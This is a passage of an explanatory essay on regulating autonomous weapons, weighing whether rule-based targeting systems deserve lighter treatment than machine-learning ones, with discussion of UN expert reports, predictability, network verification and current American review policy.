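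Before the conference, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Anews reports the agreement but doesn't quote what it says about predictability. In an earlier report, adopted by consensus in 2023, the experts said that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. These measures make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, but the 2023 report didn't specify how predictable a weapon must be.

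A group of states could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, for example through the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution there calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons. A treaty made this way might be stricter, but it wouldn't bind states that refused to join, which could include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

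### Should rule-based weapons get lighter treatment?

A government might want to regulate weapons that use machine learning strictly and rule-based ones more lightly, because people can read the rules. An inspector who reads the invented battery's rule will see that it can fire at a friendly jet whose IFF equipment is broken. She can ask who chose 300 m/s and why. If a neural network makes the same decision, she may find only numbers that nobody chose individually.

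Learned systems can also fail in ways that seem strange to people. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition networks classified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Few people would have guessed this, though they can often guess that a speed rule will have trouble near its threshold.

Rule-based programs are easier to understand than neural networks, but this advantage shrinks as the programs grow. Nobody can hold 20 million lines of code in mind, and Scharre notes that both complex rules and neural networks can be opaque to users and even designers.

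Determinism is also not a good reason to treat rule-based systems more lightly. It makes a failure easier to reproduce but not easier to foresee, and a neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic too. Computers can introduce tiny rounding differences when they add numbers in a varying order, but engineers can prevent this or test for its effects.

A small network can even be easier to analyse than a large set of rules. Consider a network that receives an aircraft's speed, rate of descent, range and IFF result, and passes them through ten artificial neurons to a single output. It contains only 61 adjustable numbers:

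4 × 10 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 61

In a common design, each neuron either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. Ten neurons therefore have at most 2^10, or 1,024, on-off patterns, and within each pattern the output follows one simple formula. A computer could check every pattern and prove, for example, that the network never recommends firing at an aircraft slower than 250 m/s. This maximum doubles with each added neuron, so nobody could check the patterns of a large image-recognition network one by one.

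The effects of an update are also easier to predict in a rule-based system. A programmer who changes one threshold can often work out which decisions it affects, while retraining a neural network may change all its weights at once. But this advantage depends on how well the programmer understands the connections between rules, as Skeel's account of the Patriot suggests.

Under current American policy, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on what it does, what it attacks and who supervises it, and rule-based weapons have no general exemption. Weapons with AI capabilities must meet additional requirements, including tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram their algorithms on new data. This seems better than completely separating the rules for rule-based and AI weapons, because a bomber that chooses its own targets could do great damage whether people wrote its rules or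 trained a network.

Regulators could still give manufacturers credit for rules that someone has inspected or proved correct. A short rule in a fixed gun with a few rounds may need much less testing than a network that searches a city for targets. But if a rule-based program is too large for anyone to understand, its manufacturer should have to provide the same test evidence and its users should accept the same limits as for a machine-learning weapon that could do as much damage.
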